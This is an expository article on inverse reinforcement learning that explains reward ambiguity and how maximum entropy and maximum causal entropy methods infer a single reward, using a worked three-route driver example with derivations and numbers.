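# Maximum Entropy and Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning as Treatments of Reward Ambiguity

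## Why does behaviour not settle what the demonstrator wants?

Inverse reinforcement learning is a family of methods for inferring what an agent wants from what it does. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes a reward function, which assigns a number to each state, action or transition, and a program searches for behaviour that earns a high total. In the inverse problem, a learner, which may be a human or a machine, infers the reward function from the recorded behaviour of a demonstrator, usually a person.

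Russell (1998), in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, posed the problem of inverse reinforcement learning. According to *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), he did so partly because computational models of human and animal behaviour are hard to specify by hand. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out which reward functions make a given behaviour optimal and offered three algorithms for choosing one. They used the term "degeneracy" to mean that a large set of reward functions fits the same behaviour.

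Even on a small map, a driver's choices do not settle which route she prefers. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) uses a map with three routes between two points to compare two models of choice. Suppose a driver on this map can either take route 3 straight to her destination or take a shared road that forks again into routes 1 and 2. Over 20 trips, she takes route 3 ten times and routes 1 and 2 five times each.

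She may prefer route 3, since she took it twice as often as either of the others. But she also split her trips evenly at each fork, which looks more like having no preference. A learner needs something besides the 20 trips to choose between these explanations.

### The problem in symbols

Researchers usually describe the demonstrator's situation as a Markov decision process. It has states (the driver is at the first fork, at the second fork, or at her destination) and actions (the roads she can take from each). A transition function gives the probability of each next state for each state and action; on this map, each road always leads to the same place. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards by multiplying a reward t steps ahead by γ^t. The driver's trips all end, so γ can be 1 for her. The environment is everything in the Markov decision process except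 the reward function.

A policy gives the probability that an agent takes each action in each state. The value of a state under a policy, V, is the expected discounted total reward from that state onwards if the agent follows the policy. An action's Q-value is the same expected total if the agent takes that action first and then follows the policy. Q* is the Q-value of an action if all later actions are optimal. If r₁, r₂ and r₃ are the total rewards the driver gets from routes 1, 2 and 3, then at the first fork Q* is r₃ for route 3 and the larger of r₁ and r₂ for the shared road. Under an optimal policy, the agent takes only actions with the highest Q* in each state.

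Ng and Russell assumed that the demonstrator's policy π is optimal and that reward depends on the state alone. Their condition takes a few lines to derive, and Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides, starts from the definition of an optimal action. List the rewards of all states in a vector R. Let P_π be the table of transition probabilities when the demonstrator follows π, and P_a the table when she takes action a everywhere. The value of a state is its own reward plus the discounted value of what comes next:

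$$V = R + \gamma P_\pi V, \quad\text{so}\quad V = (I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} R.$$

Her policy is optimal if no single action would lead, on average, to better states than the one she takes. The reward for the present state is the same whatever she does, so it drops out of the comparison, and what remains is that P_π V must be at least as large as P_a V in every state. Putting in the formula for V gives the condition, here in the general form that Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use:

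$$(P_\pi - P_a)(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} R \ge 0 \quad\text{for every action } a.$$

This is a list of linear inequalities, one for each state and action, and a learner who knows the environment and the policy can compute every coefficient. If R is zero everywhere, the left side is zero, so the condition holds for any policy in any environment. An agent with this reward is indifferent between all ways of behaving, so she might behave in the way observed. Amin and Singh point out that the zero reward remains consistent with the agent's behaviour after any number of experiments, and that a method guaranteed to recognise an indifferent agent would have to misjudge a purposeful one, because the indifferent agent can act exactly as the purposeful one does.

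Ruling out the all-zero reward does not remove the ambiguity. If some reward function R makes the observed policy strictly better than every alternative, then each inequality holds by some margin, and all of them still hold after a small enough change to any entry of R. The wider the margins, the larger the changes can be. *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) states this result in geometric terms and finds that infinitely many non-zero reward functions fit in this case, even if all multiples of a reward are counted as the same.

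### Where the ambiguity comes from

Some of the ambiguity is about units. Amin and Singh prove that multiplying every reward by the same positive number, or adding the same constant to every state's reward, leaves optimal behaviour unchanged in every environment with those states. Asking whether the true rewards are (1, 2, 3, 4) or (0, ⅓, ⅔, 1) is, they argue, like asking whether somebody counts in dollars or cents. The constant must be added to every state, however. When Ziebart and colleagues fitted a model to the trips of Pittsburgh taxi drivers, they learned a fixed penalty of 1.4 seconds for each stretch of road. This penalty did affect the choice of route, because a trip made of many short roads incurs it more often and it no longer applies once the driver arrives.

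Potential shaping is less obvious. It adds γΦ(s') − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s', where Φ can be any function of states. Along any trajectory, the additions cancel in pairs because the agent receives Φ on entering a state and loses it on leaving. Only −Φ of the starting state remains, and no action can change it. The course notes *Inverse RL* credit the idea to Ng, Harada and Russell (1999).

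In the driver's case, let Φ be 5 at the second fork and 0 elsewhere. The reward for taking the shared road rises by 5, and the reward for each of routes 1 and 2 from the fork onwards falls by 5. Someone reading the new reward function would conclude that she loves reaching the fork and hates leaving it. Yet an optimal driver would behave just as before, even if the council rebuilt the roads. The cancellation does depend on the discount factor, however. For an agent that counts the next step at half its value, the bonus of 5 is set against a penalty worth only 2.5, so the fork becomes attractive.

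Next-state redistribution changes how a reward depends on the next state without changing its expected value for each state and action. Suppose the shared road has a level crossing that is shut on one trip in five. One reward function gives the driver −10 when she finds it shut and 0 when it is open. Another gives her −2 whenever she uses the road. Both average −2 per trip on that road, so watching her at this crossing cannot distinguish them. If route 3 gives her −1 and the rest of the trip is equal, she takes route 3 under either. If a bridge then replaces the crossing, she should switch to the shared road under the first reward function, which now gives her 0 there, but stay on route 3 under the second, which still gives her −2 for the shared road.

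Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a reward depending on the next state can always be replaced by its average over next states, but the two rewards are equivalent only for one particular transition function. Ng and Russell did not encounter this kind of ambiguity, or potential shaping in general, because they let reward depend on the state alone.

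Behaviour also leaves open comparisons that the environment never forced the demonstrator to make. Amin and Singh describe a maze in which an agent always takes the shortest path to a square x. The agent may value only x, or it may also value another square, y, but less, so that it passes through y when doing so adds no steps. The same policy is optimal either way. Moving the walls can reveal the difference. In one rebuilt maze, the agent goes to y when y is at most 4 steps away and x is at least 11. Amin and Singh call this ambiguity experimental, as opposed to merely representational. They show that an experimenter who could rearrange the environment at will would need few experiments to remove it, though most learners have no such control over a person's surroundings.

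So far the learner has known the demonstrator's whole policy. In practice it has only a record of trajectories, which doesn't show what she would do in states she never visited. For example, a driver on route 2 may have passed the turning to a village five times. If she is optimal, this puts an upper limit on how much she can like the village, but no lower limit. She may be indifferent to it or may loathe it, and the record doesn't show which way she would turn once inside. This doesn't matter to an agent that drives only where she drives, but it does matter if roadworks send the agent through the village.

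The last source of ambiguity is a shortage of data, and it is the only one that more trips of the same kind will remove. The driver took route 3 on ten of 20 trips, which fits a true rate of one half, but a standard 95 per cent confidence interval for that rate runs from about 27 to about 73 per cent. The interval is wider at the second fork, where there are only ten trips. Unlike scaling or shaping, this uncertainty can mislead a learner even on the roads where the driver was observed. *Inverse Concave-Utility Reinforcement Learning is Inverse Game Theory* (2024) distinguishes the set of rewards that fit the true policy from the set that fit the policy estimated from data, so one can ask how far the second set is from the first.

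For the standard behavioural models (the assumed rules that turn a reward function into a policy), Skalse and Abate show that the ambiguity left by a fully known policy does no harm as long as the learner uses the reward in the environment where it was learned. The exception is the all-zero reward, since an agent that planned with it could do anything. Skalse and Abate also show that there is no such guarantee in a new environment. This is a problem because new environments are the main reason for wanting a reward function. A learner that only had to drive the same roads in the same way could copy the driver without inferring her reward function. The 2018 survey makes the usual argument that a slight change, such as more noise in how actions turn out, can make a copied policy useless, while the reward function still applies. Ng and Russell called the reward function the "most succinct, robust,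 and transferable definition of the task".

### The early tie-breaks

Ng and Russell dealt with the surplus of reward functions by preferring some to others. Among those that satisfy their condition, they looked for one under which the demonstrator's action beats the next best action by a large margin, added up over all states. Scaling gets in the way at once, since doubling the reward doubles the margin, so the size of the rewards needs a limit. They also preferred small rewards, and subtracted a penalty in proportion to the absolute size of each entry, which tends to leave only a few states with any reward. Amin and Singh write the two preferences as one quantity to maximise:

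$$\sum_{s}\Big(\min_{a \ne \pi(s)} \big(P_\pi(s) - P_a(s)\big)(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} R \;-\; \lambda\,|R(s)|\Big).$$

The first term is the margin in state s, up to a constant factor, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. Linear programming solves this problem quickly, which was a good part of its appeal.

The objection is that the behaviour supports neither preference. Favouring a large margin assumes that the demonstrator found her choices easy, and penalising the size of the rewards assumes that she cares about few things. Both assumptions may be false of a given person without any difference in her policy. The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, a 2018 introduction to the field, notes that Ng and Russell allowed that other heuristics might work as well. Amin and Singh say that any such objective is a heuristic.

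Amin and Singh also tested the combined rule on a ten-by-ten grid with one square worth 10, five squares worth 1 and the rest worth nothing. The learner saw the agent's full policy in a single maze. They repeated this over 100 random mazes and ten settings of λ and kept the best result, but the worst error on any square was still above 5, more than half the top reward. They compared raw numbers, so some of the error could come from a difference in units, but the result is still poor for a learner that knew the policy perfectly.

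Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, dropped the requirement to recover the right reward. They assumed that reward is a weighted sum of measurable features, such as miles of motorway or the number of left turns. The demonstrator's feature expectations are the average totals of those features along her trajectories. Her expected reward is the weighted sum of these averages, so an agent with the same averages earns the same expected reward, whatever the weights are. The learner can therefore do about as well as the demonstrator without finding out what she wanted.

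That result may be all anyone needs for copying a skill, but it mostly moves the ambiguity from the choice of reward to the choice of policy. Ziebart and colleagues object that many policies, and many mixtures of policies, produce the same feature averages, and that Abbeel and Ng give no way to choose among them. If the driver's three routes are equally long and the only feature is miles, an agent that takes route 1 every day matches her feature average perfectly.

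Some researchers still choose among rewards that fit the behaviour equally well. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the problem as ill-posed and narrows the candidates by favouring simple structure, specifically rewards that are sparse or of low rank. Others try to describe the whole set of rewards that fit, instead of picking one.

### A demonstrator who makes mistakes

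The optimality assumption also makes it irrelevant how often the driver takes each route. An optimal agent never takes a worse action, so if she is optimal, the three routes must be worth exactly the same to her. This would hold even if she had taken route 2 only once in a thousand trips. But people misjudge, get distracted and try things out, so the frequencies should count as some evidence of what she prefers.

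The usual repair is to assume that the demonstrator is Boltzmann-rational, meaning that she chooses each action with probability proportional to the exponential of its value:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta\, Q(s,a)\big)}{\sum_{a'} \exp\big(\beta\, Q(s,a')\big)}.$$

Every action has some chance of being chosen, but mistakes become exponentially rarer as the loss in value grows. The inverse temperature β sets how strongly differences in value affect the driver's choices. At β = 0 she picks roads at random, and as β grows without limit her choices approach optimal. With β = 1 and two roads, she takes the better one about 2.7 times as often as the other if it is worth 1 more to her, and about 20 times as often if it is worth 3 more.

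We can now infer something about how much she prefers one road to another from how often she takes each, which the optimality assumption did not allow. This inference relies on the rule's link between the size of a mistake and its frequency, an assumption about people that the 20 trips cannot confirm. The rule also leaves the units of the reward undetermined. Only β times the reward affects her choices, so we cannot distinguish a careless driver with strong preferences from a careful driver with mild ones.

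The rule has two versions because the formula does not specify which value Q stands for. In the optimal-value Boltzmann model, Q is Q*, so the driver at the first fork values the shared road by the better of routes 1 and 2, as though she would be sure to choose well when she got there. Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning usually uses this version, and it handles ambiguity by producing a probability distribution over reward functions. In the soft-value Boltzmann model, Q also accounts for the randomness of her later choices. Maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning uses this version and produces a single reward. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) considers both versions alongside the assumption of an optimal demonstrator and finds that each of the three leaves a set of rewards that fit. The two Boltzmann models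 are equivalent when there is only one choice to make. Here the driver makes a second choice whenever she takes the shared road, so the two models lead to different conclusions about her reward from the same 20 trips.

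## How does maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning arrive at one reward?

Maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning measures certain averages in the demonstrator's behaviour, finds the most random policy with the same averages, and derives the reward from the solution. *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey, 2010) introduced the method. It corrects the maximum entropy method that Ziebart and colleagues published in 2008, which goes wrong when actions have random outcomes.

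Both methods apply a principle that the physicist Edwin Jaynes proposed in 1957. When several probability distributions fit what we know, we should use the one with the highest entropy, because using any other means assuming more than we know. The entropy of a choice is −Σ p ln p, summed over the options, where p is the probability of each option. It is zero if one option is certain, ln 2 (about 0.69) for an even choice between two options, and ln 3 (about 1.10) for an even choice among three.

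### The most random policy that fits

The driver makes up to two choices on each trip, so the learner needs the entropy of a sequence of choices. Causal entropy adds up the entropy of each choice, given only what the agent has seen by then. Gleave and Toyer (2022) give the discounted form in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*:

$$H(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[-\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t \ln \pi_t(a_t \mid s_t)\Big].$$

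T is the number of steps, and the discount factor makes late randomness count for less, just as it does late reward. The learner looks for the policy with the highest causal entropy among those that satisfy

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t \phi(s_t,a_t)\Big] = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal D}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t \phi(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

Here φ(s, a) is a list of features and D is the demonstrator's behaviour. The two sides are the feature expectations of the policy and of the demonstrator. Abbeel and Ng had already proposed matching these expectations.

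Suppose the learner uses a single feature, which is 1 if a trip takes route 3 and 0 otherwise. Before seeing any trips, the learner has no average to match, so it only maximizes entropy. The choice at the second fork should then be even. At the first fork, the driver should take the shared road more often, since it leads to another choice. Entropy is highest when she takes it on two trips out of three, which gives each route a probability of ⅓. The first fork then contributes 0.64 and the second 0.46, for a total of 1.10, or ln 3. If the choice at the first fork were even, the total would be 1.04, with 0.69 from the first fork and 0.69 from the second on half of the trips.

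In this model, a driver with no preferences takes route 3 on one trip in three. The actual driver took it on 10 of 20 trips. Matching that average sets the probability of taking route 3 at the first choice to ½. The second choice stays even because the learner has no feature that distinguishes route 1 from route 2. The probabilities of routes 1, 2 and 3 become ¼, ¼ and ½, and the entropy falls from 1.10 to 1.04.

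### From a constraint to a reward

The reward comes from the way the learner solves this constrained problem. A standard technique is to drop the constraint and attach a price to breaking it, which turns two requirements into one quantity, the Lagrangian:

$$\Lambda(\pi,\theta) = H(\pi) + \theta^{\top}\Big(\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\phi(s_t,a_t)\Big] - \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal D}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\phi(s_t,a_t)\Big]\Big).$$

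The list θ contains one Lagrange multiplier for each feature. For a given θ, the learner finds the policy that maximizes Λ, then adjusts θ until the resulting policy's feature averages match those in the demonstrations.

It helps to put in the definition of H and collect the terms that depend on the policy:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\big(\theta^{\top}\phi(s_t,a_t) - \ln\pi_t(a_t\mid s_t)\big)\Big].$$

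This is the expected total for an agent that receives θ·φ(s, a) at each step, plus a bonus for being unpredictable. The multipliers therefore act as reward weights, and the method returns θ·φ as the reward function. Gleave and Toyer call this step "(somewhat) justified" because the equations for the policy closely resemble the ordinary equations for optimal planning.

We can derive those equations by starting from the last step, where there is no future to account for. In state s, the agent chooses probabilities π(a|s) to maximise Σ π(a|s)(θ·φ(s, a) − ln π(a|s)). Setting the derivative to zero, with a further multiplier to keep the probabilities summing to one, makes π(a|s) proportional to exp(θ·φ(s, a)). Substituting these probabilities into the sum gives ln Σ exp(θ·φ(s, a)), which is the value of being in state s at the last step, including the entropy bonus.

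One step earlier, an action is worth its own reward plus the discounted worth of the state it leads to, averaged over the possible outcomes. The agent then faces the same problem as before with these new numbers, and so on back to the start:

$$Q^{\text{soft}}_t(s,a) = \theta^{\top}\phi(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[V^{\text{soft}}_{t+1}(s')\mid s,a\big],$$

$$V^{\text{soft}}_t(s) = \ln\sum_a \exp Q^{\text{soft}}_t(s,a),$$

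$$\pi_t(a\mid s) = \exp\big(Q^{\text{soft}}_t(s,a) - V^{\text{soft}}_t(s)\big).$$

At the last step, Q^soft is θ·φ(s, a). These are the soft Bellman equations, and the policy they produce is the soft-value Boltzmann model with β equal to 1. Ziebart and colleagues note that replacing the log-sum-exp in the second line with an ordinary maximum gives value iteration, the standard algorithm for finding an optimal policy. The log-sum-exp is a softened maximum. When a state has more than one action, it exceeds the largest Q^soft in that state by at most the logarithm of the number of actions.

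For the driver, routes 1 and 2 earn nothing after the second fork, so V^soft there is ln(1 + 1) = ln 2. At the first fork, the shared road is worth 0.69 and route 3 is worth θ, which gives

$$\pi(\text{route 3}) = \frac{e^{\theta}}{e^{\theta}+2}.$$

With θ = 0 this is ⅓, as before. It equals ½ when e^θ = 2, so θ = ln 2, or about 0.69.

A learner using this method therefore concludes that she prefers route 3 by 0.69, which offsets the 0.69 that the model adds to the value of the shared road because it leads to a second choice. The optimal-value Boltzmann model adds nothing for the second choice, so under that model her even split at the first fork would mean that the two roads were worth the same to her. The size of the preference also depends on fixing β at 1. With β at ½, the same trips would give a preference of 1.39.

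### The algorithm

With more features or a bigger map, nobody can solve for θ by hand. The learner instead begins with a guess, such as θ = 0, and repeats four steps:

1. In a backward pass, work from the last step to the first and compute Q^soft, V^soft and the policy for the current θ.
2. In a forward pass, work from the starting state onwards and compute how often this policy reaches each state and takes each action.
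3. Multiply these frequencies by the features to get the policy's feature expectations, and subtract them from the demonstrator's.
4. Move θ a small distance in the direction of the difference.

The forward pass uses a simple recursion. If D_t(s, a) is the probability of being in state s and taking action a at step t, then

$$D_t(s,a) = \pi_t(a\mid s)\sum_{s',a'} D_{t-1}(s',a')\,P(s\mid s',a').$$

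The number of possible trajectories grows exponentially with their length, but neither pass has to list them.

For the driver, the learner first predicts ⅓ for route 3, against an observed ½. If the learner adds the full difference to θ at each step, θ first goes from 0 to 0.17. The prediction rises to 0.37, and the next two steps take θ to 0.30 and then 0.39. The steps shrink as the prediction approaches ½, and after 20 of them θ is within 0.01 of ln 2.

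The search cannot get stuck at a wrong answer. Write g(θ) for the largest value of Λ that any policy achieves at a given θ. For each fixed policy, Λ is a straight line in θ (or a flat surface, with several features), and the upper edge of a collection of straight lines is always convex. So g has no local minimum other than the global one, and the algorithm slides down to it. For the driver,

$$g(\theta) = \ln(e^\theta + 2) - \tfrac{1}{2}\theta,$$

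which falls from 1.10 at θ = 0 to 1.04 at θ = ln 2. The minimum is the same as the highest entropy available under the constraint. This agreement, called strong duality, is what entitles the learner to solve for θ in place of the original problem.

Gleave and Toyer write that the original problem is not convex in general, while Ziebart and colleagues treat it as convex. They use different variables. If the variables are the probabilities at each fork, the chance of taking route 1 is a product of two of them, and a constraint on that product is not linear. Ziebart and colleagues use the probability of the whole sequence of actions, given the states as they appear. The chance of taking route 1 is then a single variable, so the constraint is linear and the theory of convex optimisation applies.

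### Why the answer is also the maximum likelihood estimate

The same θ comes out of a more familiar procedure. Suppose a statistician had never heard of maximum entropy, but assumed from the start that the driver follows the soft-value Boltzmann model. He would look for the θ that makes the 20 trips most probable. A trip on route 3 has log-probability θ − ln(e^θ + 2), and a trip on either of the other routes has −ln(e^θ + 2). The total is

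$$10\,\theta - 20\ln(e^\theta+2) = -20\,g(\theta).$$

Maximizing the log-likelihood is the same as minimizing g. The log-likelihood is −22.0 at θ = 0 and reaches its maximum of −20.8 at θ = ln 2.

When outcomes are random, the equivalence needs one more condition. The log-probability of the actions in a trajectory is the sum of Q^soft − V^soft over its steps, each with its discount weight. If we replace every Q^soft using the first soft Bellman equation, most of the terms cancel, and three things are left. One is the total reward along the trajectory, another is the value of the starting state with a minus sign, and the last is a sum of terms of the form

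$$\gamma^{t+1}\big(\mathbb{E}[V^{\text{soft}}_{t+1}(s')\mid s_t,a_t] - V^{\text{soft}}_{t+1}(s_{t+1})\big).$$

These terms measure luck, as the value of the state the demonstrator could expect after her action minus the value of the state she actually reached. They average out to zero if the outcomes in the data occur as often as the transition probabilities imply. In a finite record the frequencies are usually slightly off, so maximising the likelihood and solving the feature-matching problem can give slightly different results. Gleave and Toyer regard the equivalence as a reasonable approximation for large sets of demonstrations. They also point out that when γ is below 1, the maximised quantity is a "discounted likelihood", which gives later choices less influence and no longer comes from a proper probability distribution.

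The likelihood view is useful in practice because it also applies when the reward is not a weighted sum of features. A neural network can then compute the reward, and the learner adjusts the network's parameters to make the demonstrations more probable. The resulting policy is no longer guaranteed to be the most random one that matches the demonstrations' average feature values, but according to Gleave and Toyer, the method still seems to work well.

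Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on a simulated mechanic who can test or replace parts of a car that will not start. Each action has three features: its cost to the owner, its profit for the mechanic and the time it takes. The weights on these features depend on the mechanic, since an overbooked one cares mostly about time and an unscrupulous one about profit. The researchers added random noise to each action's Q* value and had the mechanic choose the action with the highest result, so he did not follow the soft-value model exactly. Even so, the method predicted his next action better than a model based on past frequencies, even with only a tenth as much data. The researchers scored only the predictions, not the weights, so the experiment does not show how well the method would tell an honest mechanic from a dishonest one.

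### When no finite reward fits

Ziebart and colleagues state that strong duality requires that some policy can produce the demonstrator's averages and that the fitted policy has full support, meaning that it gives every action a nonzero probability.

The first can fail by chance. Suppose the level crossing is shut on one trip in five and the feature is "found the crossing shut". A driver who used that road on 18 of 20 trips and found it shut on six has an average of 0.3, but a policy can reach at most 0.2, by always taking that road. The algorithm would raise θ at every step, as though she liked finding the crossing shut, and would never converge.

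Ziebart and colleagues avoid this by using the same transition probabilities to compute both sides of the constraint. She chose the road 18 times out of 20, and the learner multiplies that frequency by the known one-in-five probability. The average becomes 0.18, which a policy can match.

The second requirement fails if the driver takes route 3 on all 20 trips. The model's probability for route 3 is e^θ/(e^θ + 2), which approaches 1 as θ grows but is below 1 for every finite θ. This is awkward because a demonstrator who always does the same thing doesn't seem like a difficult case.

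One solution, which Ziebart and colleagues mention, is to require a match only within some tolerance. If the model's probability for route 3 may fall short by 0.05, the most random acceptable policy takes it with probability 0.95, and θ is ln 38, or about 3.6. With a tolerance of 0.01, θ is about 5.3. In both cases the learner infers that she prefers route 3, but the inferred strength of that preference depends on the tolerance the learner chose. The 2008 paper explains that such a tolerance has the same effect as a penalty on the absolute size of the weights. Ng and Russell had used such a penalty on rewards to break ties, and a Bayesian would call it a prior.

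### What goes wrong when outcomes are random

The 2008 method gave each whole path a probability proportional to the exponential of its total reward. On the driver's map this is the same as the causal method, because each choice of road has only one possible outcome. The luck terms above are therefore all zero, and the log-probability of a path is its total reward minus a constant. The two methods differ only when chance affects the result of an action.

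A demonstrator might choose between a safe action worth 0 and a lottery that pays +1 or −1 with equal probability. The lottery is worth 0 on average, so in the causal method Q^soft is 0 for both actions, and she takes the lottery half the time.

There are three possible paths: taking the safe option, winning the lottery and losing it. Maximising the entropy of the path would include randomness that the demonstrator does not control, because, as Gleave and Toyer show, path entropy is the sum of the causal entropy and the entropy of the environment's own transitions. Even if all three paths were worth 0, path entropy would be highest when the demonstrator took the lottery two times in three. The arithmetic is the same as for the undecided driver on the shared road, except that here a coin toss determines the second step.

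The 2008 paper makes a slightly different mistake. It treats every chance outcome as settled in advance, so the lottery is worth either +1 or −1 and the rule for certain outcomes applies. The learner then averages over the possible outcomes. As a result, the demonstrator in this model acts as if she has already seen the draw. She takes the lottery 73 per cent of the time when it is going to win and 27 per cent of the time when it is going to lose. Overall she takes it half the time, which is correct for this symmetrical case, but she also wins 73 per cent of the lotteries she enters.

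Averaging over every possible set of outcomes is far too slow on a large problem, so Ziebart and colleagues (2008) replaced it with an approximation that assumes randomness has only a limited effect on behaviour:

$$P(\text{path}) \approx \frac{1}{Z}\,e^{\text{total reward}}\prod_t P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t).$$

Z is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. The safe path has a weight of e⁰ = 1. Winning has a weight of ½e, or 1.36, and losing has a weight of ½e⁻¹, or 0.18. The two lottery paths add up to 1.54 out of a total of 2.54, so the probability of taking the lottery is 0.61 instead of 0.50. In this model she also wins 88 per cent of the time when she takes the lottery.

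The 2010 paper describes such an agent as "paying" for its luck. Moving the probability inside the exponential turns it into an extra reward of ln P(s'|s, a), which for a fair coin is −0.69. The agent can have whichever outcome it likes if it accepts that charge. Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues (2018) make the same point in *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning*, where they call the extra reward a bias term and one of the main theoretical drawbacks of the method. In terms of the soft Bellman equations, the two methods treat the next state differently:

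$$\text{path version: } \ln\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,e^{V(s')} \qquad\qquad \text{causal version: } \sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s').$$

The first expression is never smaller than the second, and it is larger whenever the outcomes differ in value, so the bias always favours gambling.

The difference between the two versions can also be large. Gleave and Toyer describe a shortcut that leads with equal probability to a reward of 1 or −100, an example simplified from Ziebart's thesis, *Modeling Purposeful Adaptive Behavior with the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (2010). If we set that gamble against a safe action worth 0, the agent in the path version takes the gamble 58 per cent of the time, because the −100 reduces the losing path's weight to almost zero but doesn't reduce the winning path's weight. The gamble loses 49.5 on average, and in the causal version the agent practically never takes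 it.

In inverse reinforcement learning, this error distorts the reward inferred from behaviour. Suppose the demonstrator is indifferent and takes the fair lottery half the time. The path version predicts that she will take it 61 per cent of the time. If one of the features is "entered the lottery", the learner fits the lower observed rate by giving that feature a weight of −0.43. This weight implies that she dislikes gambling, although nothing in her behaviour suggests it.

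Ziebart and colleagues compared the two approaches in a simulated chase among three agents on a four-by-four grid. Each agent's attempts to move succeeded with a fixed probability between 0.2 and 1. In each of six settings, they trained both models on five runs of 40 steps and tested them on one more. The causal model consistently predicted the agents' next actions better. The test was small, but it wasn't designed to favour the causal model, since the agents followed optimal policies for a randomly chosen planning horizon, which neither model assumes.

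The path version is still used because it is easier to apply to large problems. Guided cost learning, a method that has learned rewards for simulated robots, estimates the necessary averages from sampled trajectories, so it doesn't need the transition probabilities. Because it builds on the path version, it is sound only when outcomes are certain. Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning trains a policy alongside a classifier that distinguishes the policy's actions from the demonstrator's. Gleave and Toyer say that this method can build on the causal version, but that many of its main guarantees also hold only when outcomes are certain.

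### Later extensions

Other work extends the derivation to settings with multiple agents. *The Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy for Estimating Interacting Processes* (Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey, 2013) applies the principle to equilibrium strategies in sequential games as well as to inferring rewards. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward*, Alkır, Saldı and colleagues (2026) study very large populations in which each agent responds to the overall distribution of the others. Each agent optimizes its long-run average reward instead of a discounted total. Discounting normally guarantees that repeatedly applying the soft Bellman equations converges to one solution, so they had to construct a substitute when they used their more flexible class of rewards.

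Their results for rewards that are weighted sums of features also bear on whether the method returns one reward. They use the long-run frequency of each state and action as the variables, which makes the problem convex, and prove that strong duality holds. They also show that the minimum is unique, apart from some harmless constants, if the features and transition probabilities vary enough across states and actions. This condition is easy to break, for example by adding a second feature for our driver, "took the shared road", so that the two features add up to 1 on every trip. A weight of ln 2 on route 3 and 0 on the shared road would then fit exactly as well as 0 on route 3 and −ln 2 on the shared road. Any other pair of weights with the same difference would fit equally well too, and all of them would give the same policy.

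Mai, Chan and Jaillet (2019) changed the entropy in *Generalized Maximum Causal Entropy for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They object that the standard method gives each route a probability of ⅓ when all three are worth the same. If routes 1 and 2 differ only in a short last stretch, a driver would hardly think of them as separate routes. She would be more likely to choose between the shared road and route 3, and take each half the time.

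In the simplest form of their method, the entropy of the choice in each state s has its own weight μ(s), which the learner can infer from the data along with the reward. They tested the method on 1,832 taxi journeys over a network of 7,288 road links, letting the weight depend on how many roads meet at a point and how much the routes overlap. On the fifth of the journeys kept for testing, their model's most likely route covered 89.3 per cent of the actual journey on average, against 87.6 per cent for the standard method. The improvement is modest and the model has extra parameters, but the improvement was measured on journeys that were not used to fit the model.

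If the entropy at the second fork has weight μ, the shared road is worth μ ln 2, so our driver's 20 trips give a preference for route 3 of θ = μ ln 2. The standard method sets μ = 1, which gives θ ≈ 0.69. As μ approaches 0, so does θ, but the fitted policy still takes routes 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities of ¼, ¼ and ½.

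## Does the maximum entropy principle choose between rewards or between behaviours?

The driver's inferred preference can change while the fitted policy stays the same, so it is hard to accept the common account that maximum entropy picks the least committed reward. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes the aim as finding a "distribution over reward functions" with maximum entropy, and *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* uses almost the same words, but the formulas in both assign probabilities to trajectories, not to rewards. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) more exactly describes the principle as a way to select a distribution over trajectories.

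Gleave and Toyer are partly right when they write that the learner breaks ties between reward functions by choosing the one whose policy has the highest causal entropy. Suppose the learner knows only that the driver takes route 3 half the time. Rewards of 0, 0 and 0.69 for routes 1, 2 and 3 would lead her to take them with probabilities of ¼, ¼ and ½. Rewards of 1.39, 0 and 1.61 would give probabilities of 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5, which also fit what the learner knows. The entropy is 1.04 in the first case and 0.94 in the second, so the learner rejects the second reward function.

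But reward ambiguity consists of cases where two reward functions produce the same policy. Two such functions also produce the same entropy, so comparing entropies cannot separate them.

### The argument for the least committed behaviour

Under Jaynes's principle, we should not assume more than we know when we make a forecast. If we know only how often the driver takes route 3, we have no evidence for the difference between a forecast of 0.4 for route 1 and 0.1 for route 2.

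Grünwald and Dawid (2004), in *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory*, note that the rationale for maximum entropy has often been controversial. They develop another rationale, which goes back at least to Topsøe's work in 1979. A forecaster announces a probability for each route. Nature then chooses the driver's true probabilities, which can be any that agree with the known average. If the driver takes a route to which the forecaster gave probability q, the forecaster loses −ln q. This loss, called the log loss, is zero when q is 1 and grows without limit as q approaches zero.

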